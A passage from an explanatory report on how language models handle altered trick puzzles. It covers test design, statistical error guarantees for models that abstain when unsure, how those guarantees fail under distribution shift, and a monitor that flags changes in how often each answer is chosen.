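To count as a general gain, an improvement would have to appear on newly altered puzzles without lowering scores on the originals. Making a model more literal can lower those scores. For example, Yan and colleagues' instruction to follow the literal meaning nearly halved Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems.

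The new puzzles should stay private until after the test, and there should be many of them. If a model solves about half of 30 new puzzles, the standard error of its score is about nine percentage points, so a ten-point improvement could easily be chance. Comparing the model with a second copy trained on the same number of ordinary puzzles would show whether any gain came from the trick questions or just from more practice.

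### Guarantees on abstention

Some systems use a confidence threshold with a statistical guarantee. Saeed and colleagues aim for an error rate of at most 10% among the questions their system answers. They test thresholds on questions with known answers, from the strictest threshold to the most permissive. For each threshold, they calculate an upper limit on the error rate that accounts for the limited number of questions. They stop at the first threshold whose limit is above 10% and use the one before it, which has at least a 90% probability of keeping the true error rate at or below 10%.

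This guarantee requires the calibration questions and the questions in use to come from the same distribution. The invented model from earlier is 90% confident on every puzzle and gets 95% of originals and 45% of altered versions right. If 5% of the calibration puzzles are altered, its error rate is 7.5%. With 75 errors in 1,000 answers, the upper limit is about 8.7%, so a threshold that lets the model answer everything would pass. If half the puzzles in use are altered, the error rate is 30%, even though the limit was calculated correctly for the calibration mix.

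Raising the threshold would not solve this, because the model is equally confident on both kinds of puzzle and would answer either all of them or none. A developer who knew the new mix could recalibrate for it, but Saeed and colleagues note that no such guarantee is possible for a shift that nobody has seen.

Researchers tested how often the 10% target failed in small models, with at most about four billion parameters, under shifts that included new subjects, different frequencies of the right answers, and lists of options with the right one removed. With the learned estimate of error, the target failed in three to five of 27 tests, depending on the model. If the guarantee had still held, we would expect at most about 2.7 failures. Using the model's highest option probability instead led to five to 15 failures. A better measure of confidence therefore helped considerably, even without a valid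 guarantee.

Saeed and colleagues also tried to detect which known group of questions each prompt belonged to and apply a separate threshold, with a stricter one for unfamiliar prompts, but this made little difference. Monitoring many answers together was more useful for detecting changes in answer frequency. By comparing how often the model chose each option in groups of 50 questions with the usual frequencies, they detected 95% to 99% of the changes that their other detectors missed. Such a monitor can alert a developer that the questions have changed, but it cannot show a user which answer is wrong. A few altered puzzles among many ordinary questions would also hardly affect the frequencies.
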